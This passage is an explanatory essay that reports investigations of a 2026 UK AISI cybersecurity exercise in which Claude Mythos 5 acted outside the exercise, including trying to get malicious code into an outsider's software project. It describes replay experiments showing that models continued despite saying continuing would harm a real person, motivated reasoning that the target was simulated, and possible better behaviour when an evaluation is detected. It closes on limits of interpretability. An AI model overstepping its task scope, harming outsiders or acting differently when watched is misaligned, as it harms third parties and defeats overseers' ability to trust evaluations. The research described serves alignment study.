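In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

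The model had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. This suggests an innocent explanation, that it was trying to stay within the rules but was wrong about the facts. It might instead have given little weight to harming an outsider. As with the two people who take an umbrella, the conduct depends on the product of a belief and a preference, in this case the probability the model assigned to the person being real and how much it cared about harming them.

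In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) came close to changing a model's belief while holding everything else fixed, which is hard to do with a person. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The investigators cut the record off just before the key step and edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From each edited summary, they let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it what would happen if it went ahead.

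After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it continued in every observed run. If the false belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have stopped the model.

We can't yet conclude that the model knowingly chose to harm someone. The question and the task were separate runs, and a model's answer to a question may not reflect what guides it during a long task. The investigators suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult work. The edited summaries also contained contradictory statements, which the model sometimes noticed and had to resolve. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that detected this could have correctly believed that nobody would be hurt. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left one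 model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the experiment.

When the investigators also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition changed the model's behaviour much more than facts from which the model could have inferred it. A model that follows orders but gives little weight to outsiders would behave this way, but so would one that does give them weight but fails to apply the facts it was given.

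The errors in its reasoning are a different kind of evidence. For example, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. The investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of *motivated reasoning*, probably aimed at finishing the task, but say that the motive is difficult to analyse.

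If they are right, we cannot fully separate this model's beliefs from its objective, though methods such as inverse rational control assume that we can. The model's objective seems to have influenced its beliefs, so telling it the truth once was not enough. As the task went on, the model also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, without new evidence to support this.

Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the replay often continued even though they said, when asked, that continuing would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

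Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. Without those obstacles, GPT-5.5 might try to deliver the code.

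A third possible explanation for the newer Claude models' improvement is that they behave better when they detect an evaluation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, and its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Running the same scenarios without the clues that reveal an evaluation would help to test this explanation, but only if the investigators could find all the clues the models use.

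### Do the internals settle it?

Most of this evidence is text that the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. *Mechanistic interpretability* might avoid this problem by examining the computation itself. Researchers try to find the *circuit*, or part of a network, that produces a behaviour and describe what it computes.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, each on or off, and outputs yes if exactly one is on. It has two internal units, which both take the value 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, and it outputs yes if their sum is more than 0.5. We can delete either unit without changing any output, so an investigator looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour will find two. It is also unclear whether to describe each unit as computing "exactly one input is on" or "an odd number of inputs are on", since both are correct for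 two inputs. With three inputs, the two rules would give different results when all three are on.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025) shows how common this is by searching small networks exhaustively. In one that had learned the function above, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and on average more than 500 interpretations of each. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network carried them out. Several incompatible algorithms fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

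Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This reply suits an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour and can check that it is gone. It is less helpful for someone who wants to know the network's objective, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on new ones, like the two rules for three inputs.

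An investigator can also hold explanations to a stricter standard. In the example, measuring both units would show that the network computes the same thing twice. The two circuits would then be parts of one fuller explanation, and they seemed to conflict because the investigator had asked for the smallest explanation. Stricter standards like this should rule out many of the 85 circuits, but they cannot distinguish "exactly one" from "an odd number" when there are only two inputs.

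A further source of ambiguity is the translation between a network's activations and the terms of an explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match with language models that had random weights and could not do the task, so the match came from the translation. Allowing only linear translations, such as the simple probes that read the board in Othello-GPT, prevents this but assumes that networks store information in a linear form. Researchers can partly test that assumption by changing the activations, as they did with Othello-GPT.

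Even a unique and complete description of the mechanism would not answer the question Armstrong raised with the example of the agent whose button changes at the press of a switch. Suppose investigators found a circuit in Mythos 5 that made "the target is simulated" more probable whenever the task would otherwise have to stop. They could describe the circuit as a bias in the model's beliefs that prevents the model from acting on its concern for other people, or as part of an objective that puts finishing the task first. A developer who only wants the behaviour to stop could disable the circuit without choosing between these descriptions, but anyone who wants to predict what the model would do with more accurate beliefs has to choose.
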